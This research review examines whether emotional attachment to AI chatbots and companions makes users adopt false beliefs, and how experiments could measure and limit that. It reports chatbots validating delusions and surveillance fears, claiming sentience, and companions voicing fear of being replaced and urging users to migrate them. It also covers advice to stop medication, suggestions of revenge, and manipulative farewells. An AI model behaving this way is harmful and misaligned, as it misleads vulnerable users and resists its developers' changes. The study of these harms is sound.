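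On the attachment scale, a pleasant routine with Claude counted as mild, telling it "you understand me better than anyone" as moderate, and no longer knowing who one was without it as severe. Another scale measured "reality distortion potential", the risk that Claude's replies would give the user false beliefs. A rating was severe if Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information. On a sample of conversations that people also rated, more than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one step of theirs, though that is a fairly loose test on a scale with only four steps.

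Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily. Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief, such as acting on it, appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about one in 2,100.

The 0.048% figure is probably too low, because people can act on a false belief without coming back to tell the chatbot. It also covers much more than delusions. The most common subject of distortion was what someone else thought or felt. If Ruth asked why her sister hadn't called and Claude assured her that her sister was jealous, that could count.

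Sharma and colleagues then looked at the conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, meaning a false belief, a moral judgement that was not really the user's own, or an action the user might regret. In these conversations, the more attached a user seemed, the more often the harm seemed to have happened. Harm also seemed more common the more users treated Claude as an authority, for instance by telling it that it knew better than they did. Both traits had larger associations with harm than the other two in the study, dependence and vulnerability. But this comparison combined false beliefs with regretted actions, so it doesn't show how closely attachment was associated with false beliefs alone.

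Limiting the comparison in this way was sensible, because about 40% of conversations with Claude concern software and are unlikely to change anyone's view of the world. The result is still only a correlation. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately and could not follow a person from one week to the next. If Ruth was both devoted to Claude and convinced by it on 15 December, they could not tell from that day's conversation which came first. A belief can also lead to attachment, since a user who becomes convinced that Claude has recognised her as a prophet may come to love it for that.

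Attached users may also reveal more about what they do. Suppose that 10% of attached users and 10% of other users act on something false that Claude told them. If half of the attached ones mention it afterwards but only a tenth of the others do, the rates in the records will be 5% and 1%, although attachment made no difference to what anyone did. Ruth would tell a chatbot she was fond of that she had unplugged her router, but someone who had only asked it one question about Wi-Fi would unplug theirs without mentioning it. The same model also rated attachment and harm from the same text, so an emotional writing style could have raised both ratings.

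### Beliefs that users brought with them

Sharma and colleagues sorted 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 groups. In these conversations, Claude most often distorted beliefs by validating what the user already thought, and next most often by giving exact answers about things nobody could know. It rarely invented claims outright, and it seldom argued users out of one view and into another.

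In one group, users suspected that someone was watching them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, using phrases such as "SMOKING GUN". The users came to suspect plots involving relatives, colleagues and intelligence services. In another group, users claimed to be prophets, shamans, chosen ones or God. Claude told them that their claims were true, and they built theologies around them.

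Most of the 7,200 conversations escalated in this way. Users typically asked for agreement, received it and built on it, and few checked their ideas against anything else. Of the three outcomes that theory allows, this looks like hardening or drift, and rarely like adoption. Users' beliefs could still change a great deal. A man might start out puzzled by a coincidence and end up believing in an international plot, even if Claude agreed with him at every step.

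An emotional bond with Claude could have made its agreement more convincing, but validation can persuade people without one. In the experiments, sycophantic chatbots swayed people who had only just started using them.

Users seem to have liked these conversations. Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. This makes sense because people can notice when a message they sent was badly received, while someone who has adopted a false belief thinks it is true.

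### Nineteen chat histories

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines the chat histories of 19 users who had shown delusional thinking, a total of 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some of the histories came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them, and others through a public survey or journalists. An AI model checked every message for 28 features, such as whether the user expressed love or the chatbot claimed to be sentient.

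All 19 users expressed some kind of friendship with the chatbot, and all treated it as a person. The paper reports romantic interest from 15 users in one place and from all 19 in another. Some of the friendship was light-hearted, as when one user thanked the chatbot for being "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for".

After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also tended to continue for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. A bond may therefore have exposed users to a false belief for longer, whether or not it made the belief more convincing. But people who enjoy a conversation may both flirt more and stay longer, so the romance may not have caused the extra length.

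In the three messages after a romantic one, users were less than half as likely as usual to say something delusional. This result fits less well with the idea that love led to delusion, since romantic and delusional messages apparently occurred in different parts of a conversation. Love could still have affected beliefs more slowly, over weeks.

The researchers left out histories that showed no delusions, so, like Lofland and Stark, they had no comparison group of people who formed a bond without adopting the belief. If nearly everyone who writes thousands of messages to a chatbot expresses some friendship towards it, we would expect to find friendship in all 19 histories even if it had no effect on belief.

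Mehta and colleagues worked from nearly the same histories, so their evidence that user and chatbot influence each other does not come from an independent sample. They found that chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages and users in 15.3% of theirs. The chatbot's influence on the user was long-lasting only by comparison, since half the effect of a single chatbot message was gone by the user's next turn. The lasting effect came from many such messages accumulating.

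### Reports from users and their families

Romantic attachment was much less common in a larger collection of cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts that people had submitted through the Human Line Project's website. Users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the rest. Raters with clinical experience judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions. They found romantic attachment to AI in only 15 of the 185, or 8%.

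The difference in method probably explains much of the gap. A chat history includes things that a user would never put on a form, while a short report includes only what its writer remembered and thought worth mentioning. The true figure for people in this situation may be anywhere between the two.

Companionship was the most common reason given for using a chatbot, but it appeared in only 20% of the reports. This figure is hard to interpret because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about reasons. Among users who wrote about themselves, 32% mentioned companionship and 34% mentioned creative work or leisure. Many people in these reports probably didn't go to a chatbot looking for a friend, though some may have come to see it as one.

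Only five reports mentioned a religious or spiritual reason for using the chatbot, while 19 described religious beliefs during the episode and 17 described mystical beliefs about technology. The most common theme by far was that AI is conscious, which appeared in 57 reports. The religious ideas may have mostly developed during use, but some writers may have left out their original reasons.

The reports partly support the idea that users lose touch with people who might object. Of the reports, 57% described social isolation and a third described the breakdown of a relationship. But isolation appeared in 84% of the accounts by relatives and others, whose form included a direct question about it, and in only 31% of users' own accounts. People who develop delusions also often withdraw from others, whatever caused the delusions.

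These percentages describe people who believe that AI has harmed them or someone close to them. Nobody verified the diagnoses, and the raters agreed only moderately about who had delusions. The reports also can't show how common such cases are, because nobody knows how many went unreported. Chandra and colleagues cite a news report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, and Morrin and colleagues put ChatGPT's users at 900 million a week, but dividing the first number by the second wouldn't give a meaningful rate.

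The Human Line Project also supplied many of the 19 chat histories, so the two collections may include some of the same people. The researchers who studied the histories say they also interviewed many of the same users. These several lines of evidence about delusions may therefore depend heavily on one support group.

### How nine users described it

Interviews can at least establish roughly the order in which events happened. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had lost touch with reality while using a general-purpose chatbot. They had often started with practical tasks such as creative work. Over time, many turned to the chatbot for emotional support or role-play, or worked intensively with it on large theories. The chatbot praised their ideas strongly, and some came to see it as an intellectual authority.

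Several of the nine came to believe that the chatbot was alive or sentient, and some became attached to it, including romantically, without having set out to. Their attachment developed during use, which rules out the simplest selection explanation, that lonely people who already hold unusual beliefs choose a companion chatbot. It remains unclear whether attachment led people to think the chatbot was alive or the belief led to the attachment.

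Some users may have been influenced more by the chatbot's authority than by any affection for it. A person who spends weeks developing a theory with a colleague who seems brilliant can become convinced that it is right without being especially fond of the colleague. In Sharma and colleagues' records too, users who gave Claude authority most often treated it as an expert, mentor or adviser, and less often as a divine being, a parent or a partner.

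### A companion and a lost religion

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) includes the case most like a religious conversion, that of someone who had left a religion. The study draws on interviews with 13 people in relationships with AI, a survey of 43, and 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, an online forum with more than 75,000 members. None of the 13 interviewees had planned to start a romance with an AI. They had first used it for job applications, work advice, writing or role-play, and their relationships had lasted about ten months on average.

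A few participants said their companion had changed their beliefs in important ways. One of them, identified as P3, had left a religion and attributed this to the companion's influence, so the relationship presumably began before the change in belief. The case is also unusual because the belief was not about AI.

Lee and colleagues do not report what the companion said about religion, or whether P3 already had doubts. The companion may have argued against the faith, agreed with doubts that P3 raised, or only listened. P3 was one of several participants who valued talking to an AI without being judged, and someone whose family or congregation would be shocked by a doubt might voice it first to an AI. In that case, the companion would have helped P3 leave without persuading P3 of anything.

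P3 had also written instructions to shape the companion's personality. If the companion was sceptical about religion, its scepticism may partly have come from P3. A later interview can't establish how much the bond mattered, since people who change their minds tend to retell the past to fit their new views. The case shows that a person can credit an AI companion with changing their religious beliefs, and that this may happen to people who report no delusions or harm.

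Other interviewees' accounts suggest that people can form a strong bond with an AI, and even love it, without believing that it is conscious. A family therapist said that she loved her companion "even knowing that he's not human and he doesn't love me back". Participants with more technical knowledge tended to attribute their companions' apparent independence to patterns in the training data.

Companions sometimes made that belief hard to question. Some survey respondents said their companion became angry or frustrated when they doubted its agency, which made it seem more authentic to them. Several companions, including P3's, said they were afraid of disappearing when the company changed its models. Many participants then moved their companion to another company's AI by copying over its memories and instructions, and the companion often encouraged them to do so. These participants at least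 acted as if their companion had something to lose, though some may have moved it only to keep a relationship they enjoyed.

Disagreement could also strengthen a relationship. For some people, the first time their companion "called out" something they had said was a milestone. A companion that sometimes objects could change the user's mind, and its objections may also make its agreement more credible.

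### Trust in a companion's judgement

Chat histories from people who hadn't come forward to report harm suggest that treating a companion as a friend is more common than relying on its judgement. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 histories from 110 of the Replika and Character.AI users Hwang and colleagues surveyed. They excluded histories that consisted only of role-play, and three to five people labelled each remaining history.

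| What users did | Histories, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| Treated the companion as someone with experiences of its own | 58 (51%) |
| Treated its personal advice as credible and trustworthy | 22 (19%) |
| Gave it authority over an important emotional judgement | 13 (11%) |
| Showed signs that it had undermined their trust in themselves | 2 (2%) |

In the first row, one user asked a companion about its life as a spy and offered to listen. The judgements in the third row concerned questions such as whether the user was overthinking a relationship problem. Ruth would belong in that row if she asked her companion whether she was right to be hurt by her sister and accepted its verdict. Such a verdict can change what someone believes about a person they know. It is less clear whether users would also trust the companion about vaccines or taxes, which it has no special standing to judge.

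The table probably understates what devoted users do, because many of the histories were very short. Among the 63 people whose records had usable dates, the median history covered about two and a half hours. Five people's histories contained 61% of the messages that showed any signs of overreliance, so a study of typical users could easily miss the relationships in which a bond would have the most influence.

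### Cases where the order is clearer

In some cases, the attachment must have come first because the belief depends on it. One of the 19 users in the chat histories believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and he wanted to kill its staff in return. When he told the chatbot, it suggested trying to bring her back and then taking revenge. His attachment supplied the motive and the subject of the belief, and the chatbot encouraged it, but it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

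Jaswant Singh Chail, who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle, believed that he would be reunited after death with Sarai, his Replika companion, according to *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which summarises an Associated Press report of his court case. The judge found that he had been psychotic but was still criminally responsible. His belief in a reunion must have formed after the relationship began, but his plan to kill the Queen may have come earlier. If it did, the relationship could have encouraged the plan but not created it.

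Another of the 19 users started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. The user could well have grown fond of the character before forming this belief, since writers and readers often grow fond of characters they know are invented. But hours of reading the character's replies could have produced the belief without much affection.

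It is harder to tell whether attachment or belief came first in a case that CBS News reported. A ChatGPT user named Small waited on a beach one evening for someone the chatbot had promised would come. When Small asked for reassurance, it replied, "Yes, love. I'm sure." The endearment suggests the relationship was affectionate by then, but Small already believed in the meeting enough to go to the beach. The chatbot also directly assured Small of something false, which might have been enough to convince a user who trusted it but felt no affection for it.

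Some people developed extreme beliefs without an obvious emotional bond with the chatbot. *Lost in Delusion* describes a man, emotionally fragile after a break-up, who came to believe he was living in a simulation. The chatbot told him to stop his prescribed medication, take more ketamine and cut off everyone he knew. The paper classes this chatbot as an "oracle authority" and the chatbots in some other cases as romantic partners.

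In most cases where a bond clearly came first, the user's beliefs were about the AI itself or the relationship with it. Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial likewise found a change in beliefs about AI. P3's departure from a religion is the main exception, and also the least detailed case.

### Winning other people over

Like Miss Lee's converts, some chatbot users tried to spread what they had learned. Yang and colleagues' interviewees publicised work they had done with AI, contacted outsiders and pursued patents. One said that "the Tao was speaking directly to me" and had given them a job to do. In two of the 19 chat histories, users expressed a need to alert authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. In Sharma and colleagues' records, some users who had adopted false beliefs were preparing public announcements.

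The most ambitious attempt, also among the 19 histories, was by a user who tried to found a church after long discussions about a psychedelic drug, psychiatric misdiagnosis and new discoveries in physics. The user wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. The summary of this history includes no mention of followers.

There is a reason to expect few of these users to attract followers. Miss Lee asked her recruits to accept that somebody else had the truth, and they could all accept the same person. A chatbot that validates grand identities tells each user that they are the chosen one, which gives users little reason to follow one another. They may also be losing the friends they would need to recruit, if the broken relationships in Morrin and colleagues' reports are typical.

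Beliefs that the AI is conscious could spread more easily, because many people can share them without competing. Forums about AI companions show both how this might happen and what hinders it. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, about a third of the discussion concerned changes to AI models and how to cope with them. Members also gave one another acceptance they often lacked elsewhere. Because the forum offers friends who share the experience, it resembles Miss Lee's household much more than a private conversation with a chatbot does.

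Yet the forum did not simply promote belief in AI consciousness. For the version of their survey shared there and on r/AIRelationships, Lee and colleagues had to remove questions that might imply that AI is conscious. Interviewees said some users regarded companions as machines, while others suspected there was more to them. Those who voiced that suspicion on Reddit were often attacked, and one quoted the usual reply as "you're mentally ill, go touch grass".

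According to Lee and colleagues, these attacks have pushed the two camps apart. If the people who suspect that AI is conscious end up in forums of their own, they will have friends who agree with them and hear few objections. Lofland and Stark list both as conditions for conversion. Such a forum could turn a private suspicion into a shared spiritual belief. But it would also attract people who already held that belief, so finding that its members agree would be weak evidence that it had persuaded them. Researchers would also need to know what members believed before they joined, and none of these studies collected that information.

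Some communities have also formed to help people leave such beliefs behind. CBS News reported that two support groups, one for friends and loved ones, had over 300 members worldwide. People who had lost time, money and relationships to a belief they built with a chatbot could talk there to others with the same experience.

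## How to measure influence that comes from a bond

Researchers could measure how much a bond adds to persuasion by randomising both who forms a bond with a chatbot and who hears it argue for a claim. Kirk and colleagues randomised warmth for a month, and the short experiments have often randomised arguments. Combining the two is expensive, because the extra influence of a bond is probably small and detecting a small interaction effect takes thousands of people.

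### Randomising the bond and the argument

Half of the participants would talk to a warm chatbot for several weeks and half to a neutral one. Near the end, half of each group would hear their chatbot argue for a claim while the other half discussed something unrelated with theirs. Everyone would rate the claim at the start and at the end. The interaction effect is the shift in ratings the argument causes in the warm group minus the shift it causes in the neutral group.

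The experiment needs the two groups that hear no argument because a month of friendly conversation could make people more agreeable on any survey question. The neutral chatbot should behave like an ordinary assistant. A deliberately cold one, like those in Kirk and colleagues' trial, might make people resist an argument they would normally accept.

Keeping the words the same is difficult in a conversation, where each reply depends on what the user has written. Yazan and colleagues came close by giving their assistant prepared arguments and a template for its answers: one sentence answering the question, three bullet points and a closing suggestion to reconsider. Researchers could have both chatbots deliver the same fixed passage. This would show how much extra weight people give to the same words from a chatbot they are fond of. But a bond may also make people listen longer or object less,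 and measuring those effects would require a second version of the experiment with free conversation.

Even with a fixed passage, the warm chatbot might persuade people because of its manner or its sycophancy over the previous weeks. A study could avoid this problem by having everyone spend a month with the same warm chatbot, then hear the passage either from that chatbot or from a new one that behaves identically. The two groups would differ only in their history with the source, so this design comes closest to testing whether Ruth would have believed Len's speech from a stranger. The new chatbot would have to deliver the passage immediately, because Hwang and colleagues found that people can come to see an unfamiliar chatbot as similar to their old companion within weeks.

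### How many people it would take

Suppose the argument alone moves opinion by 0.36 SD, as one open conversation did in the universal basic income experiment, and a bond adds a fifth of that, about 0.07 SD. Each group has *n* people.

The average opinion of a group of *n* people has a standard error (its typical chance error) of 1/√*n* SD. The interaction combines four such averages, whose squared standard errors add up to 4/*n*, so its standard error is 2/√*n* SD.

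By convention, researchers count a result as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They usually also want 80% power, meaning that if the effect is real, four out of five such experiments would detect it. For that, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total:

2.8 × 2/√*n* = 0.07, so √*n* = 80 and *n* = 6,400

Four groups of 6,400 make 25,600 people, about 100 times as many as the two groups of about 120 needed to detect the effect of the argument itself. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, explains why in the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction has twice the standard error of a main effect estimated from the same data, and it is often smaller. Detecting an interaction half the size of the main effect takes 16 times as many people. Here the interaction is about a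 fifth of the size, so detecting it takes about 100 times as many.

Asking for opinions at the start means the experiment needs far fewer people. Most of the variation in final opinions comes from differences that existed before anyone talked to a chatbot, and researchers can subtract what the first answers predict. If first and final answers correlate at 0.8, this removes 0.8² = 64% of the variance. With 36% left, each group needs 0.36 × 6,400 ≈ 2,300 people instead of 6,400.

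| What the bond adds to the argument | Interaction effect | People per group | With baseline answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much again | 0.36 SD | 240 | 90 |
| Half as much again | 0.18 SD | 970 | 350 |
| A fifth | 0.07 SD | 6,400 | 2,300 |

A correlation of 0.8 is realistic for political opinions. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* adjusted for six earlier measurements of each person's opinion and other information. The standard error of its main estimate was 0.018 SD, less than half what we would expect from the group sizes alone.

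Four groups of 2,300 people would still be more than four times as many people as Kirk and colleagues recruited for their month-long trial. At their rate of £12 an hour, 20 conversations of about seven and a half minutes each would cost £30 per person, or roughly £280,000 in total, before surveys or bonuses.

Asking each person about several claims could further reduce the number of participants needed. Suppose everyone rates ten claims and the chatbot argues for five of them, chosen at random for each person, so that each person's ratings of the other five serve as a comparison. If ratings of different claims were unrelated and everyone were equally persuadable, about 920 people would give as much information as 9,200 people who each rated one claim. Neither condition would hold exactly, so the study would need more than 920 people, but it might need no more than the 1,820 who finished Kirk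 and colleagues' trial.

### Weak bonds and small studies

These calculations assume that everybody bonds with the warm chatbot and nobody bonds with the neutral one. Randomising warmth produces a much smaller difference in attachment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots raised sadness at parting by only 6 points out of 100, even compared with cold ones. If half of the people with a warm chatbot became attached, and a fifth of those with a neutral one, the gap in attachment would be 30 percentage points. The interaction would then shrink to 0.3 × 0.07 = 0.021 SD, and the experiment would need 11 times as many people.

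That is a strong reason to recruit people who already have a companion and randomise only whether they hear the passage from it or from a stranger. This design would require help from the company that runs the companion. The result would apply only to people who form such bonds by choice, but they are the people of most interest.

Few studies in psychology are large enough to detect interactions, even under better conditions. Sommet, Weissman and colleagues examined 159 studies from influential psychology journals and found a median power of 18% to detect a medium-sized interaction. At that power, more than four out of five studies would miss a real medium-sized interaction. Without baseline answers, an experiment with 400 people in four groups, about the size of the flood-barrier study, could reliably detect only interactions of 0.56 SD or more. That is larger than the whole assumed effect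 of the argument.

Yet many small studies report interactions. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, attributes this partly to researchers trying many analyses until one works, and partly to their inferring that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. Suppose an argument moves opinion by 0.20 SD among people with a warm chatbot and by 0.15 SD among people with a neutral one, each with a standard error of 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the difference between them is 0.05 SD with a standard error of 0.13, which is not evidence that warmth mattered.

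### What to measure besides opinion

A survey immediately after the argument could miss much of a bond's effect, because the bond might mainly make a belief last longer. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants answered questions again in September 2026, when only about 14% of the AI's original effect remained. At that rate, a shift of 0.36 SD would shrink to 0.05 SD. If regular talks with a companion preserved half of the shift, 0.18 SD would remain. The difference of 0.13 SD would be nearly twice the 0.07 SD assumed at the start. The universal basic income experiment can't show whether a bond makes beliefs last, because the researchers cancelled their second follow-up survey when the first showed such a small effect.

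Researchers also need to measure action separately from opinion. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, which meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two studies, the conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get them to sign. Opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. A companion might therefore get a user to act on a belief without making her any surer of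 it, and a study that measured only opinions would miss that influence.

Resistance to correction matters because friends and relatives may later challenge a belief that someone got from a chatbot. Researchers could have a person rebut the chatbot's claim to participants in every group and see whether those who used a warm chatbot give up the belief less readily. The debriefing at the end of a study, when researchers explain what was false or one-sided, could serve as this test without extra groups, since every participant needs a debriefing anyway.

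Ending the bond could show whether the belief depends on it. The faith of the student who left Miss Lee's group may have depended on such a bond, since he lost it after leaving. Researchers could randomly assign people to lose access to the chatbot after either five or ten weeks, and ask everyone about the claim at week nine. If belief had faded more among those who had already lost access, this would suggest that the relationship had been sustaining it. The chatbot would have to avoid the claim between weeks five and nine, because repeating it to those who still had access could also explain the difference.

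How much companions influence people in daily life also depends on how often a claim comes up, so even an accurate estimate of the interaction would not show the size of that influence. Velez and colleagues recommend that future evaluations measure how often claims come up. They had expected nearly everyone to hear about universal basic income, but 60% eventually did. They estimate that reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks without the news story and suggested topics they added partway through.

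### Benchmarks, simulated users and audits

Existing tools measure parts of this process. Kaffee and colleagues' INTIMA benchmark sends a model 368 messages, such as thanks for being the only one who truly understands the user, and records whether each reply encourages companionship or sets boundaries. Kaffee and colleagues derived the message types from 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship. The benchmark could help researchers choose which models to study, but each test is a single message without a real user, so it can't show whether anyone becomes attached or changes their mind.

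Persuasion benchmarks measure changes of mind among people who have just started using the chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. In the first experiment, the models raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees by about 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. That ranking might not hold after a month of use, because people may not grow fondest of the model with the best arguments.

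Classifiers that label saved conversations can be used to study real relationships, but they can show only associations between attachment and belief. Anthis and colleagues point out that outside researchers also seldom have access to companies' systems for analysing these conversations, so they simulated conversations instead, with one AI model writing both sides. This protects privacy and lets researchers vary one behaviour at a time. But the simulated conversations had at most eight turns and involved no person whose beliefs could change. Simulations can also misrepresent what chatbots do. When Google DeepMind tested a model for manipulative tactics, the model used them more often with simulated users than with real ones.

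Audits check what a chatbot says, not how it affects what users believe. Velez and colleagues suggest that outsiders regularly send chatbots the same questions and watch for answers that become more political. This could catch a company that had secretly changed its chatbot's instructions. But an auditor with a new account sees only how the chatbot responds to a new user. A better audit of companion chatbots would use test accounts with different histories, some affectionate and some businesslike, and send the same question about vaccines or an election from each. This would show whether the chatbot makes different claims to attached users.

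### Manipulation tests by AI developers

Google DeepMind has published the method behind the manipulation tests for its Gemini 3 Pro model. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with the model for at least five turns. The model had a hidden goal, and in one version the researchers also told it to use manipulative tactics. A comparison group read one-sided information on cards. Afterwards, participants could act on their view, for example by giving up part of a bonus to support a campaign.

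In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the hidden goal. The extra tactics often made no detectable difference to what people believed or did, and appeals to guilt or fear were associated with less persuasion. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict influence. For example, an AI companion that persuaded people through their fondness for it might not use any of the eight tactics counted.

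These studies recorded both people who switched sides and people who became surer of their existing view. But they tested one conversation with an unfamiliar model, not a long relationship. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship, romance and mental health among the settings that still need testing. Results from other topics may be a poor guide to these settings, since the model was much more persuasive about investments than about supplements.

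Google DeepMind's separate five-day trial of personalised chatbots comes closer to measuring a bond's influence. It measured closeness and then tested whether people would accept bad suggestions, but it randomised personalisation rather than the bond. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related risks in documents about their models, but these references don't show whether the companies have tested their models on people who have used them for months.

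Some existing longer studies from outside these companies could help. The moral and charity tasks in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial could show whether warmth increases influence. *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of more than 30,000 conversation turns, appears to come from the same 770 Italians whom Carrillo and colleagues studied. It could show whether influence grows as people get used to a chatbot, although participants also hear more arguments over that time.

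### Consent and the choice of claims

An experiment on this influence would try to make people fond of a chatbot and then use that fondness to change their beliefs. Participants should know that this might happen, but telling them too precisely could remove the effect being measured. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, disclosing the intent to persuade reduced persuasion by 0.25 standard deviations compared with an AI label alone. Disclosure also lowered warmth ratings by 5 points on a 100-point scale, so it could weaken the bond as well as the persuasion.

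If disclosure reduced an effect of 0.36 SD by 0.25 SD, only 0.11 SD would remain, and a bond that increased this remainder by a fifth would add about 0.02 SD. A reasonable compromise is a general warning, like the one on Velez and colleagues' consent form, that doesn't reveal when the persuasion will come or what it will be about. Every group should receive the same warning, so that it doesn't create a difference between them, and people should be able to withdraw their data once they learn the study's purpose.

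The claims should be harmless if participants go on believing them. Google DeepMind's researchers invented investment funds, supplements and campaign groups, and Yazan and colleagues invented a city with a flood problem. Invented claims are safer because participants can't act on them later, for example by buying the supplement. They also make it easier to keep the groups comparable, because no participant has read about them elsewhere. But they probably favour the chatbot, since participants have no prior opinion about them and don't know anyone who disagrees. A bond that can change someone's view of an imaginary flood barrier may not change their view of abortion. Real but minor claims, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, would be a useful middle ground.

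### Debriefing and withdrawing the companion

After each Google DeepMind study, participants watched a video and read an explanation, then had to take a quiz to show that they had understood it. People who have had a long relationship with a chatbot may need more help, because someone who trusts a chatbot might discount what a researcher says about it. Researchers should ask about participants' beliefs again some weeks later and offer further help to anyone who still believes a false claim.

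Taking the chatbot away can also hurt people. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of users grieving when companion apps shut down or changed. In their trial, participants received information every week and could press a button to report harm and end the conversation. They used the button only for technical problems. At the end, the researchers explained the study's aims and gave everyone resources on relationships with AI. Letting people keep the chatbot would be kinder in the short run but could deepen the attachment the study created. Excluding people who are very lonely or unwell would protect them, but the study would then leave out those who may be most at risk.

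Natural experiments let researchers study a bond's influence without creating or breaking bonds themselves. When a company changes a companion's personality, researchers can compare the companion's users with users of a similar product that did not change. Suppose the companion used to make a certain claim, and after the update, agreement with that claim falls by 6 points among its users and by 2 points among the other product's users. The estimated effect of the update is the difference, a drop of 4 points. Researchers would need to have surveyed both groups before the update, and they could not tell whether agreement fell because the bond weakened or because the new version stopped making the claim.

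A gradual release would give better evidence. If a company gives a warmer version of its AI to a random tenth of its users a month before the rest, it has randomised warmth, often on a larger scale than any academic trial. Researchers would only need to survey both groups about their beliefs during that month.

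## Ways to limit influence that comes from a bond

Developers and lawmakers already have rules for companion AI, although experiments have yet to measure a bond's influence directly and many of the rules address other harms. To limit that influence, they could make strong bonds less likely to form, restrict how a chatbot argues, keep users in touch with people who disagree, or restrain the company that runs the chatbot. The evidence is best for measures that address the chatbot's arguments, because researchers can test a warning in a single conversation.

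### Making a chatbot less of a companion

The most direct approach is to train a model to show less relationship-seeking behaviour. A developer could make it less warm overall, or keep the warmth but remove its claims to have feelings, a family or a life between conversations.

In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, so making an extremely warm companion only somewhat less warm might increase users' attachment. Belief in AI consciousness rose steadily with warmth, so the same change should still weaken that belief.

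The case for stopping AI companions from claiming feelings is stronger, because users treat such claims as evidence. One of the 16 young adults in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* asked her companion whether he would find her if he came into the real world. He said he would, right away, and she concluded, "I think he probably really did love me." Another participant's companion told her that its existence was "simply the truth". Removing such claims would give users less reason to form false beliefs about the AI, but it might not affect their views on subjects such as taxes or vaccines.

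Users who value the pretence would lose something if companions stopped claiming human experiences. One participant's companion claimed to be autistic, as he was, and to have had similar trouble with its family. He said this helped his mental health and added, "I really do think the $40 is worth it." A companion could still tell him that many autistic people have such trouble, but he might find that less comforting than hearing it from someone who seemed to have been through it.

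Developers could also limit what a companion remembers. Two participants felt closer to companions that recalled details about them, but memory did little to strengthen bonds in the trials. A companion that forgot Ruth's mother was ill would be much less useful to her, so limiting memory doesn't seem worthwhile.

Session limits reduce the time a user spends with a chatbot, whether or not she is attached to it. They should therefore do more to limit the effect of repetition than to reduce the extra weight a bond gives each remark. A limit could also cut a user off while she is distressed, and a determined user could open another app.

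### Letting users leave

A user who finds it hard to say goodbye to her AI companion will hear more of what it tells her. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each app. In each conversation, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said it was leaving.

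Five of the apps, including Replika and Character.AI, answered 37.4% of these goodbyes with an emotionally manipulative message. Some companions acted hurt, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some pretended to hold the user back physically. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never did this, so developers can evidently avoid it. The goodbyes did not come from real users, although the paper describes them as real. Each conversation also started with no history, so long-term users might see these tactics more or less often.

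De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. When the chatbot replied with an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it replied "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to messages, while time rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds.

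People stayed mostly because they were curious or annoyed, and neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. Among 250 people who kept writing after a chatbot's manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite about it. In a second experiment, the "one more thing" tactic worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

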